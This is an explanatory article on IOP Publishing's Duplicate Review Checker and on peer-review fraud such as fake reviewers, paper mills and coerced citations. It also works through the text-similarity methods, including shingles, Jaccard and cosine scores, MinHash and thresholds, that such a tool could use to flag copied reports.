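# IOP Publishing's Duplicate Review Checker and the detection of fraudulent peer reviews

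## How journals use peer review reports and how the reports can be faked

On 5 May 2026 the physics publisher IOP Publishing announced the Duplicate Review Checker, machine-learning software that compares each peer review report with earlier ones and alerts staff to repeated text. The publisher piloted the tool in 2024 and now runs it on all the journals it owns and on some it publishes with partners, as Holst wrote in *New IOP Publishing tool detects duplicate peer reviews* (2026).

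IOP Publishing belongs to the Institute of Physics, a British charity and society for physicists, and its net income covers around 85% of the institute's annual operating costs, according to IOP's *Scientific publishing* page. The publisher produces about 36,000 journal articles and 21,000 conference papers a year, along with books and the magazine Physics World. IOP Publishing's *About us* page lists 104 journals, around half of them issued with or for other societies and research organisations, and 530 staff in eleven countries. About 35,000 people sent in reports for the journals in 2025, according to Research Information's *IOP Publishing celebrates outstanding peer reviewers*. The company therefore holds the large stock of reports on related subjects that a search for copied text needs.

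### From submission to decision

In peer review, a journal asks researchers in the same field to judge a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. Authors submit manuscripts to IOP journals through an online system. IOP Publishing has used ScholarOne Manuscripts for this since 2013, according to Silverchair's *Case Study* of the publisher. Reviewers log in to a similar system, and someone other than the named reviewer may be using the account.

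IOP Publishing's *Video transcript* of a short film for authors describes the next steps. Office staff run plagiarism-checking software on the manuscript, but not on the reviewers' reports that arrive later. An editor then reads the manuscript to see whether it suits the journal and looks for at least two reviewers who know the subject. Authors may suggest reviewers. If the journal uses one of them, the rules in IOP Publishing's *The review process on our journals* require it to choose a second reviewer itself.

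Reviewers normally have two weeks to submit a report. IOP Publishing's *Reviewer Guide* (2026) asks them to score the manuscript on criteria such as scientific rigour and clarity, and to write comments for the authors that begin with a summary of the work and then list major and minor points by number. Reviewers can use a separate box for comments that only the editor will read, such as a suspicion of misconduct. They also recommend acceptance, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. Acceptance without changes is very unusual, and the guide asks anyone who recommends it to give detailed reasons.

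The editor weighs the written reports and scores together. If the reviewers disagree, an adjudicator, often a member of the journal's editorial board, forms an opinion of the paper before reading the reports. Most IOP journals reject more than half of the manuscripts they receive. A manuscript that needs changes goes back to the authors, and the revised version goes to one or all of the original reviewers. With two reviewers per paper, one fake report is half of the editor's outside advice.

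### Who sees a report

Few people see a peer review report. The authors receive the comments meant for them, without the reviewer's name. The editor and the journal's staff see everything, board members may learn who the reviewers are, and a reviewer who assesses a revised version may see the other reports on that manuscript. IOP Publishing's *Ethical policies for reviewers* require board members to keep reviewers' names secret. In its *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017), the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity that issues guidance to journals, asks reviewers not to discuss a manuscript, even after the review is over, unless the author and the journal agree.

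These rules protect honest reviewers from angry authors, but they also protect reviewers who copy reports, because an author who receives a vague report can't tell that someone at another journal received the same one. A publisher can search the reports in its own database, as Day did at SAGE Publishing in *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud* (2022). But SAGE treated the comments as confidential and possibly as personal data under European privacy law, so Day released neither the data nor the code. Nobody could compare one publisher's reports with another's. Notman reports in Chemistry World that editors also could not see which manuscripts authors had submitted to rival publishers until the STM Integrity Hub, a shared industry platform, began to look for duplicate submissions.

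Open peer review lets outsiders check some reports for copied text. The term has several meanings, but here it means publishing the reports beside the article, with or without the reviewers' names. IOP Publishing calls this transparent peer review and offers it on all its fully open-access journals, under a licence that allows anyone to reuse the text. The reports appear only if the journal publishes the article and the authors and every reviewer agree, so reports on rejected manuscripts stay hidden and a fraudulent reviewer can opt out.

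Researchers and amateur investigators without access to a publisher's database have to rely on the reviews that journals publish, though there can be many of these. For *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, Barnett and Rodgers (2025) gathered 37,332 reviews from four journals that publish every review and every version of an article. They also sampled 200 of the published reviews and found that readers opened each one about 1.2 times a year on average. Publishing reviews therefore makes it possible to discover a copied report, but hardly anyone is likely to come across one by chance.

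### Invented reviewers, rings and paper mills

Day counts any dishonest attempt to influence the process as peer-review fraud. The crudest version needs little more than a free email account. An author submits a paper and suggests reviewers, giving email addresses that the author controls. The reviewers may be invented, or they may be real scientists who never learn that their names were used. When the journal sends an invitation, the author accepts it and reviews their own paper.

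Editors began to report such cases around 2011. Bell, Kingori and Mills (2022), in *Scholarly Publishing, Boundary Processes, and the Problem of Fake Peer Reviews*, traced them through the archives of COPE and Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn papers. In one early case, an editor distrusted the address an author had supplied for a reviewer and sent the invitation both there and to the reviewer's university address. The real reviewer declined, but a review came back from the supplied address within hours.

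Fast reviews also exposed Hyung-In Moon, a South Korean researcher on plant compounds whose case became the best known of 2012. Claudiu Supuran, who edited the Journal of Enzyme Inhibition and Medicinal Chemistry, became suspicious when reviews of a paper by Moon came back in a day or two. As more of Moon's manuscripts arrived, Supuran noticed that many of the suggested reviewers had Gmail or Yahoo addresses, according to Akst in *Scientists Review Own Papers*. Moon admitted to posing as some of the reviewers and to asking colleagues for reviews. A fake report does not by itself make a paper bad, and two other reviewers to whom Supuran had sent the first paper also liked it.

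Moon's colleagues are a small example of collusion, a different kind of fraud. In a review ring, several researchers agree to review one another's papers favorably. They can do this under their real names, in which case checking email addresses won't detect it. Collusion is also hard to distinguish from ordinary friendly reviewing. Bell and colleagues give the example of particle physics, where papers have hundreds of authors and the people competent to review a paper are often among them. Friendly reviews between people who know each other are hard to avoid in such a field, but a ring is fraudulent because its members agree to trade them.

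Paper mills brought the method to a commercial scale. A paper mill is a business that produces fake or worthless manuscripts and sells their authorship. Because it has many papers to get published, it benefits from having its own reviewers. According to Day, a mill can plant a reviewer by creating a reviewer account and recommending it to the journal, or by submitting a paper through a false author account, which the journal may later invite to review someone else's work.

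On 26 March 2015 the open-access publisher BioMed Central retracted 43 papers from at least 13 journals. Its editors had noticed wrong email addresses and other oddities in November 2014. According to the retraction notices, a third party had supplied made-up reviewer details for many manuscripts at different journals, as Grant reported in *Mass Retraction*. COPE had warned in 2014 of agencies that sold ready-written manuscripts and then supplied the reviews.

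Several publishers responded by no longer letting authors suggest reviewers; Taylor & Francis did so in 2016. Bell and colleagues consider this an overreaction. Retraction Watch counted 319 papers retracted for fake reviews between 2012 and 2016, when researchers published two to three million papers a year, and a small number of authors accounted for most of the 319. That count, however, excludes fraud that nobody caught or that didn't lead to a retraction. Bell and colleagues add that publishers benefit from being seen to act, which is a fair warning about any publisher's announcement of a new detection tool, including IOP Publishing's.

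SAGE retracted 122 papers in December 2021 over manipulated submissions or reviews. Two months later, IOP Publishing withdrew 350 papers from two conference proceedings for reasons that included missing peer review and manipulated citations. The updated text of *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) lists both episodes. In 2023 Hindawi, which the publisher Wiley had bought two years earlier, retracted more than 8,000 articles that came from paper mills. Wiley estimated the year's lost revenue at $35–40 million and decided to drop the Hindawi name, according to *Correcting the record* (Lumb, 2024).

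Hindawi's retractions make it hard to still call the whole problem tiny. But the number of retracted papers doesn't show how many reports were fake, because an honest reviewer in a hurry can also approve a fake paper. Day, who now runs a company that sells fraud detection to publishers, told Notman that around one paper in 50 shows patterns typical of paper mills. Notman's article gives no comparable estimate for fake reports.

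### Reviewers who demand citations

A reviewer can also cheat without a false name or an accomplice, by coercing citations. A coerced citation is one that the paper does not need but the author adds because a reviewer or editor demanded it. The journal Bioinformatics looked into one reviewer's recent reports and found that they asked for an average of 35 extra citations each, about 90% of them to the reviewer's own papers. Most of the others were to papers that cited the reviewer heavily and had the reviewer's name in the title. The wording of the reports strongly suggested that the reviewer's verdict depended on whether the author added the citations. Wren, Valencia and Kelso announced in *Reviewer-coerced citation* (2019) that the journal had banned the reviewer.

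Authors seldom complain in public about reviewers who demand citations. Barnett and Rodgers found an exception in a 2024 article whose authors cited 13 works at the reviewers' insistence, "although they are completely irrelevant to the present work". Surveys suggest that such demands are common. *Cite-seeing and reviewing* reports that 22.7% of 220 researchers at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences had received a review that asked for unnecessary references to the reviewer's publications. In a larger survey of about 12,000 researchers, 14.1% reported that journal editors had coerced them into adding references.

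Barnett and Rodgers identified 441 open reviews in which the reviewer had asked for a citation to their own work and the first version of the article had none. Reviewers approved the second version in 92% of cases where the authors added such a citation and 76% of cases where they did not. The gap is not an exact measure of the citation's effect, because Barnett and Rodgers had not planned this comparison and authors who ignored the request may have ignored other criticism as well. Some requests are legitimate, since reviewers are experts and an article sometimes should cite their work. IOP Publishing asks reviewers to justify each reference they suggest, and its editors may remove any that are not justified.

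A reviewer can demand citations in a report that contains nothing specific to the manuscript, then reuse the report for other manuscripts. Groups that produce many generic reports, usually to gain citations, are called review mills.

### What a report costs and what it earns

Reviewing is voluntary work, and doing it properly takes effort. IOP Publishing's editors rate every report from 1 to 5. Reports rated 5 discuss essentially all sections of the manuscript, compare the work thoroughly with the existing literature and tend to fill at least one A4 page. Many reviews elsewhere are much shorter. In Barnett and Rodgers's collection, the median length was 202 words and a quarter of the reviews had 67 or fewer, although more than a quarter were of revised versions, which may need only a short note.

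IOP Publishing rewards each reviewer with a 10% discount on the fee for publishing an open-access article. The discount lasts two years, and any co-author can claim it, according to IOP Publishing's *Recognition for reviewers*. The best reviewers receive a certificate and Trusted Reviewer status, and they can win annual awards. *How Does MDPI Support its Reviewer Community?* (2026) explains that the publisher MDPI also offers fee vouchers for reviews and may promote excellent reviewers to a journal's reviewer board. A board position counts as editorial standing on a CV.

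Reviewers can also collect their reports in a public record, the Web of Science Reviewer Recognition Service, formerly Publons. IOP Publishing suggests using the record to support an application for a green card, the US permanent residence permit. To protect anonymity, the service shows only the journal's name and the year, so readers can see how many reports someone has written but not whether they were careful or copied. The citations that some reviewers extract from authors may be worth more than these benefits, since promotions, tenure and prizes can depend on citations, according to *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers*.

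IOP Publishing requires reviewers to submit an original assessment and forbids them to have a language model write it. A reviewer who pastes in an old report avoids nearly all of the work. Generic text is unlikely to receive a rating of 5, but the reviewer gets the discount and the entry in the record whatever the rating, as long as nobody notices the copying.

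## What IOP Publishing's Duplicate Review Checker does

IOP Publishing built the Duplicate Review Checker to catch this kind of copying. The company had already found similar reports during another investigation. When it withdrew 350 conference papers in February 2022, Rachael Harper, its head of marketing communications, listed the signs of manipulation. They included peer review reports that resembled each other in content and format, and citations in nearly all the papers to unrelated work by the conference organiser and others at the organiser's institutions, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts 350 papers at once* (2022).

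That investigation began with a tip from Nick Wise, a graduate student at Cambridge, and with nonsensical wording that screening software had found in some of the manuscripts. The investigators then found the similar reports, among other things. The checker starts with the reports instead, searching all of them for repeated text whether or not anyone suspects the paper.

### From pilot to routine use

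Kim Eggleton, the company's head of peer review and research integrity, writes in *Peer review beyond trust* that the software was developed and piloted in 2024. It checked reports dating back to 2020. By the time Holst announced it on 5 May 2026, it was part of the company's internal publication workflow.

Neither the announcement nor the company's support page on the tool names the partner journals that use it, whereas IOP Publishing's *Ethical policy for journals* lists the partner journals it covers. Around half of the company's journals involve another organisation, so "some partner journals" could mean a handful or several dozen. A reviewer who recycles reports at a partner journal that does not use the tool may go unnoticed, unless the archive also holds that journal's reports.

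### What happens to a report

When a reviewer submits a report to a journal, the checker automatically compares the text with the archive of about half a million earlier reports. If it finds a close match, it immediately alerts the editorial team. This alert, or flag, means that a person needs to look at the report, not that misconduct has been found.

The suspected duplicate then goes to the company's Research Integrity team. If the team confirms the duplication, it discards the report and the journal appoints new reviewers, according to IOP Publishing's support page, *Duplicate Review Checker*. The company does not describe how the team investigates, but someone would at least have to compare the matching reports and check whether the rest of the new one deals with the manuscript.

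Holst describes this last part differently in the announcement, where every duplicate report goes to the Research Integrity team for investigation and "in these cases, the duplicate report is discarded". Read literally, that means the company throws out everything the software flags, and the investigation decides only what happens to the reviewer. The support page has no date, so the company may have changed its procedure or may just have worded it more carefully the second time. The support page's version is more plausible, because it uses the words "potential" and "suspected" for duplicates and because Eggleton writes that the tool is not meant to replace human judgement. It is also the only version that gives a reviewer with an innocent explanation a chance to have the report kept.

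Discarding a report delays the authors, who may have had nothing to do with the copying. Reviewers have become harder to find. Journals needed an average of 2.3 invitations for each completed review in 2018 and now need 4.5, according to *The unseen work that helps peer reviewers make a difference* (Eggleton, 2026). Once a replacement accepts, they have the usual two weeks to write a report. This delay is still much better than discovering the copying after publication, and the main benefit of an immediate alert is that it reaches the editor before they make a decision.

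The checker cannot detect a generic report the first time a reviewer submits it to IOP Publishing, because it compares reports only with the publisher's own archive. This is true even if the reviewer has already sent the report to ten journals at other publishers. Only the second use can trigger an alert, and by then the journal may have accepted or rejected the first manuscript based on the same text.

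### What the search found

Holst writes that among the half a million reports, the software identified nearly 2,500 cases in which more than 60% of the content closely matched other reports. *AI in Peer Review*, a survey of the subject by Dase, Colin-Arce and colleagues from the University of Victoria in Canada, gives more detailed figures for reports from 2020 to 2025. It takes them from a 2026 news story by Naddaf in Nature.

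| Overlap with another report | Reports found | Share of all reports | Share of the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | just under 2,500 | about 0.5% | 100% |
| 80% or more | more than 750 | about 0.15% | about 30% |
| Exact copy | 89 | about 0.02% | about 4% |

Each row includes the rows below it. About one report in 200 shared most of its text with another, but only about one in 5,600 was an exact copy. A search for exact copies would be far simpler to program, but it would have missed about 96% of the matches. Evidently, people who reuse reports usually change something, even if only the manuscript's title or a sentence or two.

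Roughly 1,700 of the matches score between 60% and 80%. These are the hardest to interpret, because up to two fifths of such a report may be new and could contain a real assessment of the manuscript. They are also the most sensitive to the formula used, since the same pair of reports can score above 60% on one formula and below it on another.

The company found some of the repeated text in reports on several manuscripts and some under different reviewer names. The second pattern is more suspicious because it suggests that one person controls two reviewer accounts or that two people share a template, whereas a researcher who sends the same page to three journals under one name may just be lazy. Holst gives no numbers for either pattern. A match does not prove fraud, since many referees use templates "for innocent and sensible reasons", as Adam Day, the data scientist who ran the earlier search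 at SAGE, said in Retraction Watch's *How to find evidence of paper mills using peer review comments* (2022).

Duplicates made up half a percent of reports but may have affected a larger share of manuscripts, because a manuscript usually has at least two reports. If every manuscript had exactly two, half a million reports would cover 250,000 manuscripts, and 2,500 duplicates, each on a different manuscript, would have affected 1% of them. The true share could be lower if some manuscripts received several duplicates, or higher because reviewers also report on revised versions, so the same number of reports covers fewer manuscripts. The workload for investigators looks manageable, since 2,500 matches spread evenly over six years come to about eight a week, which a small team could read by hand.

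It is unclear what the 2,500 are, because Holst counts "cases" while Dase and colleagues count reports. Two matching reports could be one case or two reports, and the total may or may not include the original that a reviewer copied.

### Why the company treats copied text as a warning

The first of Eggleton's two reasons for taking duplicates seriously concerns quality. A good report comments on the findings of one particular manuscript, so a text that can be sent unchanged to several authors cannot be a proper assessment of any of their papers. Even if the reviewer meant no harm, an editor who receives such a report has learned nothing about the manuscript and can reasonably ask someone else to review it. The argument is strongest for exact copies and weaker for a report that opens with three stock paragraphs and then finds a real error in the statistics.

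The second reason concerns fraud. Eggleton writes that duplication is "highly unusual in legitimate peer review" and can be a strong signal of coordinated misconduct. The company's figures cannot settle this claim, because they show that heavy overlap is rare among all reports but not how much of it comes from honest reviewers. Determining that would require the results of the investigations.

Both reasons rest on a broader argument that journals can no longer rely on trust in a reviewer's identity, independence and expertise. According to Eggleton, besides planting reviewers, paper mills now use guest editorships and seats on editorial boards, and insert references for paying customers. Eggleton proposes keeping the trust but adding checks at every stage, from the funding of research to corrections after publication.

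IOP Publishing already had several such checks for manuscripts. It uses Alchemist Review, developed with the technology companies Hum and GroundedAI, to look for problems with quality, fit and references. It also uses ImageTwin, which searches for duplicated or manipulated images, and the STM Integrity Hub. The Duplicate Review Checker extends this screening to reviewers' reports.

### "Machine learning" and "AI"

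Holst and Eggleton describe the checker as using machine learning, meaning software that derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them all. Dase and colleagues call it an AI tool. The Association of Learned and Professional Society Publishers (ALPSP, 2026) also lists it as "AI-powered" in its innovation awards, so the label is not used only by outsiders.

Neither term reveals much about how the checker works. IOP Publishing has described it only as a search for text that closely matches other reports. A program can count the words that two reports share without machine learning. A learned model might help it recognise paraphrases, or ignore phrases that appear in thousands of honest reports, but the company has not said that its tool does either. The terms also do not mean that the checker can recognise a report written by a language model.

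### What IOP Publishing has not disclosed

The announcement, the support page and Eggleton's essay on trust do not name the algorithm, give the formula for the percentages, or state the overlap score at which the software flags a report. The published counts start at 60%, but the company may use a different threshold in daily work. It also has not explained how the checker treats a reviewer who repeats points from their first report when assessing a revised manuscript. Holst defines a duplicate as the same report sent for multiple submissions, which suggests that the checker excludes such cases.

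The checker has no published error rate, either for false positives (flagged reports that turn out to be innocent) or for copied reports it misses. IOP Publishing should be able to supply the first figure easily, since its staff investigate the flags, but it has not said how many of the nearly 2,500 matches they examined or confirmed. Without those numbers, the total counts similar texts and can't be used to estimate fraud.

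The published totals also leave out the number of reviewers involved. They could come from twenty accounts that each sent more than a hundred copies, which would point to organised abuse, and the company could deal with that by closing the accounts. But they are also compatible with two thousand people each reusing a report once, which would be a different problem, perhaps one for reviewer training.

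IOP Publishing can discard a report and appoint new reviewers while a manuscript is still under review, but many of the reports from 2020 to 2025 must have led to decisions long before the checker scanned them. The company has not said how many of those manuscripts it published, whether it had any of them reviewed again, or whether it corrected or retracted any because of a match.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. A review mill that knew the threshold could edit its reports to fall just below it, and the reports are confidential. Neither reason justifies withholding the number of confirmed duplicates or affected papers, which would help a dishonest reviewer very little.

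In the announcement, IOP Publishing promised to "openly share insights into how the tool was developed" with publishers that want to build their own. It linked the promise to its membership of Purpose-Led Publishing, a coalition of not-for-profit physics publishers. The offer covers insights, not the software, and is addressed to publishers, who could receive the details in private. No public technical account appears to have followed by early December 2026. ALPSP rated the checker Highly Commended in its 2026 awards and described it as a model that other publishers can use, but also as "proprietary". Its description gives the number of highly similar reports as more than 2,400, which fits the earlier total and adds no results from the months since the announcement. Indian Printer and Publisher's *IOP Publishing’s new tool to detect duplicate peer reviews* went further than the company's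 own text and called the checker the first of its kind, although Day's search at SAGE came years earlier.

### Conference proceedings

In October 2026 the company was in the news again for retracting nearly 100 papers from three series of conference proceedings. The papers contained tortured phrases, which are odd synonyms that replace standard terms so that plagiarism software won't recognise a copied passage. One paper used "savvy lattices" for smart grids and "shrewd homes" for smart homes, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026). The largest group, 43 papers, came from the materials science and engineering series.

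These retractions are not evidence for or against the Duplicate Review Checker, because the fault was in the manuscripts and the tool checks only reviewer reports. IOP Publishing has announced the tool for journals and has not said whether it also covers reports on conference papers. One of the three series, Journal of Physics: Conference Series, publishes proceedings despite its name.

It matters whether the checker covers proceedings because that is where the company found similar reports in the 2022 case. Some authors in those two volumes told the company that the conference had accepted their work immediately and sent them no reports. Retraction Watch quotes Harper as saying that IOP Publishing responded with automatic checks for known tortured phrases and a new submission platform that shows how organisers handle the papers.

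## How software measures the overlap between two reports

IOP Publishing has not explained how the Duplicate Review Checker calculates overlap. There are several standard ways to do it, and they can give very different scores for the same two reports. Suppose a journal receives these two very short reports on different manuscripts:

> Report A: The paper on solar cells is interesting. The English is poor. Please cite recent work.

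> Report B: The paper on gas sensors is interesting. The English is poor. Please cite recent work.

The reviewer has changed two words out of fifteen.

### Exact matches and shared sentences

The simplest test is whether two texts are identical. A program first removes differences in formatting, such as capitals, punctuation and extra spaces, so that they don't hide a copy. It then applies a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts always produce the same number and different texts almost never do, so the program only has to check whether the number is already in the archive. This is very fast, but it misses the overlap between A and B because changing a single letter produces a different number.

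Exact matching also needs a minimum length. In *Bad smells in reviewers’ reports?*, Hubert, Cabanac and Labbé (2024) examined 320,380 first-round reports published by MDPI and found 223 that were one word long, such as "accept" or "none". Some of these were data errors, but real one-word reports will match each other without any copying.

To find partial copies, a program can split the reports into sentences and count the ones they share. A and B have two sentences in common and four different sentences between them. The Jaccard similarity is the first number divided by the second:

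J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of sentences in the two reports, A ∩ B is the set of sentences that appear in both, A ∪ B is the set that appear in at least one, and the bars mean "the number of". The score is 2/4, or 50%. Rearranging the sentences doesn't affect the score, but changing one word in a shared sentence lowers it, because that sentence no longer matches. If the reviewer had also replaced "poor" with "bad" and "recent" with "new", the score would be zero.

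### Shingles

Short overlapping sequences of characters or words, called shingles, avoid this problem. The first three five-character shingles of "solar cells" are "solar", "olar " and "lar c". Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* applied the Jaccard formula to sets of shingles and used the method to group more than 30 million web pages.

After cleaning, A and B each contain 79 different five-character shingles. They share 65 of these, and each has 14 of its own, so the Jaccard similarity is 65/93, or 70%. This is higher than the sentence score because changing a word affects only the shingles that include part of it.

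The right length for a shingle depends on the texts. If shingles are too short, nearly all English texts contain the same ones and appear similar. If they are too long, each small edit lowers the measured similarity more. The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* recommends five characters for emails and nine for long documents such as research articles. Most peer review reports are closer in length to emails. The choice affects even the similarity of A and B, which is 61% with nine-character shingles and 59% with ten.

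Hubert and colleagues also looked for sequences of at least ten words that appeared in more than one report, a much stricter test than matching five characters. It can find a copied passage in an otherwise new report, but it misses text that the reviewer has edited every few words.

All these methods compare wording, not meaning. They will find little in common between "The English is poor" and "The language needs improvement".

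### Word counts and embeddings

Another approach ignores the order of the words and only counts them. Each report becomes a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. Mathematically, such a list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar they are:

cos(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

In this formula, aᵢ is the number of times word i appears in report A, bᵢ is the number of times it appears in report B, and Σ means the sum over all words. The result is 1 if the reports use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common.

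A and B both use "the" and "is" twice and share nine other words that appear once in each. The top of the fraction is therefore 2×2 + 2×2 + 9 = 17. Each report also has two words of its own, so the bottom is √19 × √19 = 19. The cosine similarity is 17/19, or 89%.

Cosine similarity ignores word order, so it works well when a reviewer has moved text around, but it also scores "Accept the paper, do not reject it" and "Reject the paper, do not accept it" as 100% similar. Common words are a bigger problem, because they make unrelated texts look similar. Programs can leave them out or give rare words more weight. Without "the" and "is", the score for A and B falls to 9/11, or 82%.

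Software can try to compare meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred long. A neural network trained on large amounts of text converts each report into such a list, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software can then compare the lists with the same cosine formula. The score for A and B would depend on the network, and nobody could work it out by hand.

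A good embedding can match the two sentences about bad English above, even though the only word they share is "the". But it will also match sentences from two honest reviewers who independently noticed the bad English. Two careful reports on the same manuscript should agree about many things, so they may get a high embedding score without any copying. A high embedding score is therefore weaker evidence of copying than a high shingle score.

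### What "60% overlap" can mean

Jaccard similarity treats both reports equally. Broder also defined a one-sided measure, containment, which is the share of one text that also appears in the other:

C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

For A and B, two of the three sentences in each report appear in the other, so the containment is 67%. The same two reports now have six different scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
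|---|---|---|
| Exact match | texts differ | 0% |
| Jaccard similarity of sentences | 2/4 | 50% |
| Containment of sentences | 2/3 | 67% |
| Jaccard similarity of five-character shingles | 65/93 | 70% |
| Containment of five-character shingles | 65/79 | 82% |
| Cosine similarity of word counts | 17/19 | 89% |

The differences grow when the reports have different lengths. If a 10-sentence report and a 30-sentence report share 8 sentences, their Jaccard similarity is 8/(10 + 30 − 8) = 8/32, or 25%. Yet 80% of the short report appears in the long one, and 27% of the long one appears in the short one. All three numbers are correct, but only one is above 60%. Even when two reports are the same length, a Jaccard similarity of 60% means they share 75% of their content.

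Holst wrote that "more than 60% of the content closely matched other reviews". This sounds like containment, because it describes a share of the report's content. It is not clear whether the content was measured in words, sentences or something else, or how similar text must be to count as a close match.

The plural "reviews" is also ambiguous, because the company may have added up passages that match several different reports. Hubert and colleagues describe an MDPI report that shared long passages with two reviewers' reports on another paper. If a reviewer takes 30% of a report from one source and another 30% from a second, 60% of the report is copied, but it overlaps with each source by only 30%.

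Containment is the more natural measure of copying. A reviewer who adds several new paragraphs to an old report lowers the Jaccard similarity, but the new report still contains all of the old one. But containment is unreliable for very short reports. A report that consists only of "The English is poor" is 100% contained in A, in B and probably in many honest reports.

### Searching half a million reports

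To find every copy in an archive, a program has to consider all possible pairs of reports. Half a million reports form about 125 billion pairs (500,000 × 499,999 / 2). In *CS246*, a Stanford course on large datasets, Leskovec (2025) assumes that a computer makes a million comparisons per second. At that speed, the search would take about 35 hours. But if each comparison took a millisecond, which is realistic for some detailed methods, it would take four years.

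Checking one new report is far easier, since it only has to be compared with the 500,000 old ones. That takes half a second at Leskovec's speed and about eight minutes at a millisecond per comparison. Half a million reports over six years is around 230 a day, so a couple of computers could keep up even using the slower method. A publisher mainly needs a faster method for the first search through its archive.

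The usual solution combines two techniques. MinHash reduces each report to a short list of numbers, called a signature, and locality-sensitive hashing uses the signatures to find pairs that are probably similar. With signatures of 100 numbers, it works like this:

1. The program splits each report into shingles.
2. A hash function assigns a random-looking number to every shingle, and the program keeps only the lowest number in each report.
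3. The program repeats this with 99 other hash functions. The 100 lowest numbers are the report's signature.
4. It divides each signature into 20 bands of five numbers. If two reports have the same five numbers in at least one band, they become a candidate pair.
5. It compares only the candidate pairs in full.

The second step works because each of the 93 different shingles in A and B is equally likely to receive the lowest number. If one of the 65 shared shingles gets it, the program keeps the same number for both reports, and otherwise it keeps different numbers. The chance of agreement is therefore 65/93, which is the Jaccard similarity. About 70 of the 100 numbers in the two signatures should agree, so the program can estimate the similarity without processing the text again. The signatures also need little storage, since Leskovec calculates that those of 100,000 documents take up 40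 megabytes, and half a million would therefore need 200 megabytes.

The bands determine which pairs the program compares. If two reports have a Jaccard similarity of s, the chance that they agree on all r numbers in a band is s^r. The chance that they don't is 1 − s^r, and the chance that this happens in all b bands is (1 − s^r)^b. The chance that they agree in at least one band and become a candidate pair is therefore:

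1 − (1 − s^r)^b

For A and B, the chance of a match in any one band is only about 17%, but with 20 bands the chance of at least one match is about 97.5%. The following table shows the result for different similarities, along with an alternative that divides the same 100 numbers into 25 bands of four:

| Jaccard similarity | Chance with 20 bands of 5 | Chance with 25 bands of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 4% |
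| 0.3 | 5% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 19% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | more than 99.99% |

With 20 bands of five, the program misses a fifth of the pairs with a similarity of exactly 60%. With 25 bands of four, it misses only 3%, but it has to compare many more pairs that turn out to be dissimilar. These extra comparisons only add computing time, because the last step removes the dissimilar pairs, but the program can't recover a similar pair that never becomes a candidate. *Finding Similar Items* therefore recommends a setting that produces more candidates when it is important not to miss anything.

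A more generous setting won't fully solve the problem of reports with different lengths, because MinHash estimates Jaccard similarity, not containment. The 10-sentence report that shares 8 sentences with a 30-sentence report has a Jaccard similarity of 25%. If their shingles overlap to the same degree, 20 bands of five give the pair only a 2% chance of becoming a candidate, although 80% of the shorter report is copied. Broder found a way to estimate containment from samples of shingles, but the samples have to grow with the length of the document. Another option is a text search engine such as Elasticsearch, which Day used in the SAGE study to retrieve the most similar reports before scoring them with several measures.

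### Choosing a threshold

A checker only has to determine whether the similarity between two reports is above a threshold, not measure it exactly. Broder made this point about web pages in *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents*. The number of flags depends heavily on the threshold. Hubert and colleagues found that 0.8% of the MDPI reports had a similarity of at least 90% with another report, and 1.6% had a similarity of at least 75%. At IOP Publishing, lowering the threshold from 80% to 60% more than tripled the number of matches.

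Lowering the threshold catches more copies that a reviewer has edited, but it also flags more honest reports. Because honest reports are far more common than copied ones, these false positives can outnumber the copies caught. Suppose 1,000 of 500,000 reports are copies, and a high threshold catches 900 of them while flagging one honest report in 1,000. Staff would have to read about 1,400 reports, nearly two thirds of them copies. If a lower threshold caught 980 copies but flagged one honest report in 100, staff would have to read almost 6,000 reports to find 80 more copies, and five out of six flags would be wrong.

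Day kept the highest-scoring 0.1% of results for each measure. This is a practical way to get a manageable list from different formulas, but it always flags some results, even if nobody has copied anything. Day also suggested choosing a cutoff based on how the scores are distributed.

A publisher with enough staff could choose a better threshold by reading a sample of pairs at each level of similarity, including some below the current one, and recording how many are copies. It would have to repeat this for every similarity measure, since a score of 60% on one is not equivalent to 60% on another. It should probably also set a higher threshold for short reports, where a couple of common sentences can make up most of the text.

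### Why shared mistakes matter

Reports A and B score high for overlap, but this is weak evidence of copying because they share only boilerplate. Many reviewers complain about the English and ask for recent references, and two of them could easily use the same words without copying.

If both reports said "Plese cite recents work", the overlap scores would hardly change, but copying would be a more likely explanation, because two reviewers are very unlikely to make the same two mistakes in the same sentence independently. Day used this idea to search for copied reports, manually picking out sentences that contained obvious errors and appeared in many reports.

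A garbled sentence shared by two reports is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared stock sentence. If a fraction p of honest reports contain a certain sentence, a second report is about 1/p times as likely to contain it when the reviewer copied it as when they wrote the report independently. That factor is 20 for a stock sentence that appears in one report in 20, and 100,000 for a garbled sentence that appears in one report in 100,000.

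Unusual wording can serve the same purpose even without spelling mistakes. In one of the MDPI examples, reports on two papers both contain requests for changes "to improve the quality and interest of readers and researchers". Two people are very unlikely to have come up with this phrase separately.

People who speak the same first language often make the same errors in English, so a single shared error such as "informations" is weak evidence of copying. A shared error also can't show who copied from whom, or whether both reviewers used the same template.

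Software can use shared mistakes without identifying them as mistakes if it weights each word or shingle according to how rare it is in the archive. Misspellings and strange phrases then get high weights, while boilerplate gets very low ones. The program shouldn't correct spelling when it cleans the text, because that would remove the shared misspellings.

### Where machine learning can help

Of these methods, only embeddings require machine learning. Hashes and shingles are enough to find reports that a reviewer has pasted and lightly edited. Day concluded that a list of hashes for exact copies, combined with a text search engine for partial ones, would find most of the cases in the SAGE study.

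Machine learning could also help decide which matches to flag. A model could combine the overlap score with other information, such as the length of the reports, the rarity of the shared phrases and whether the reports came from different reviewer accounts.

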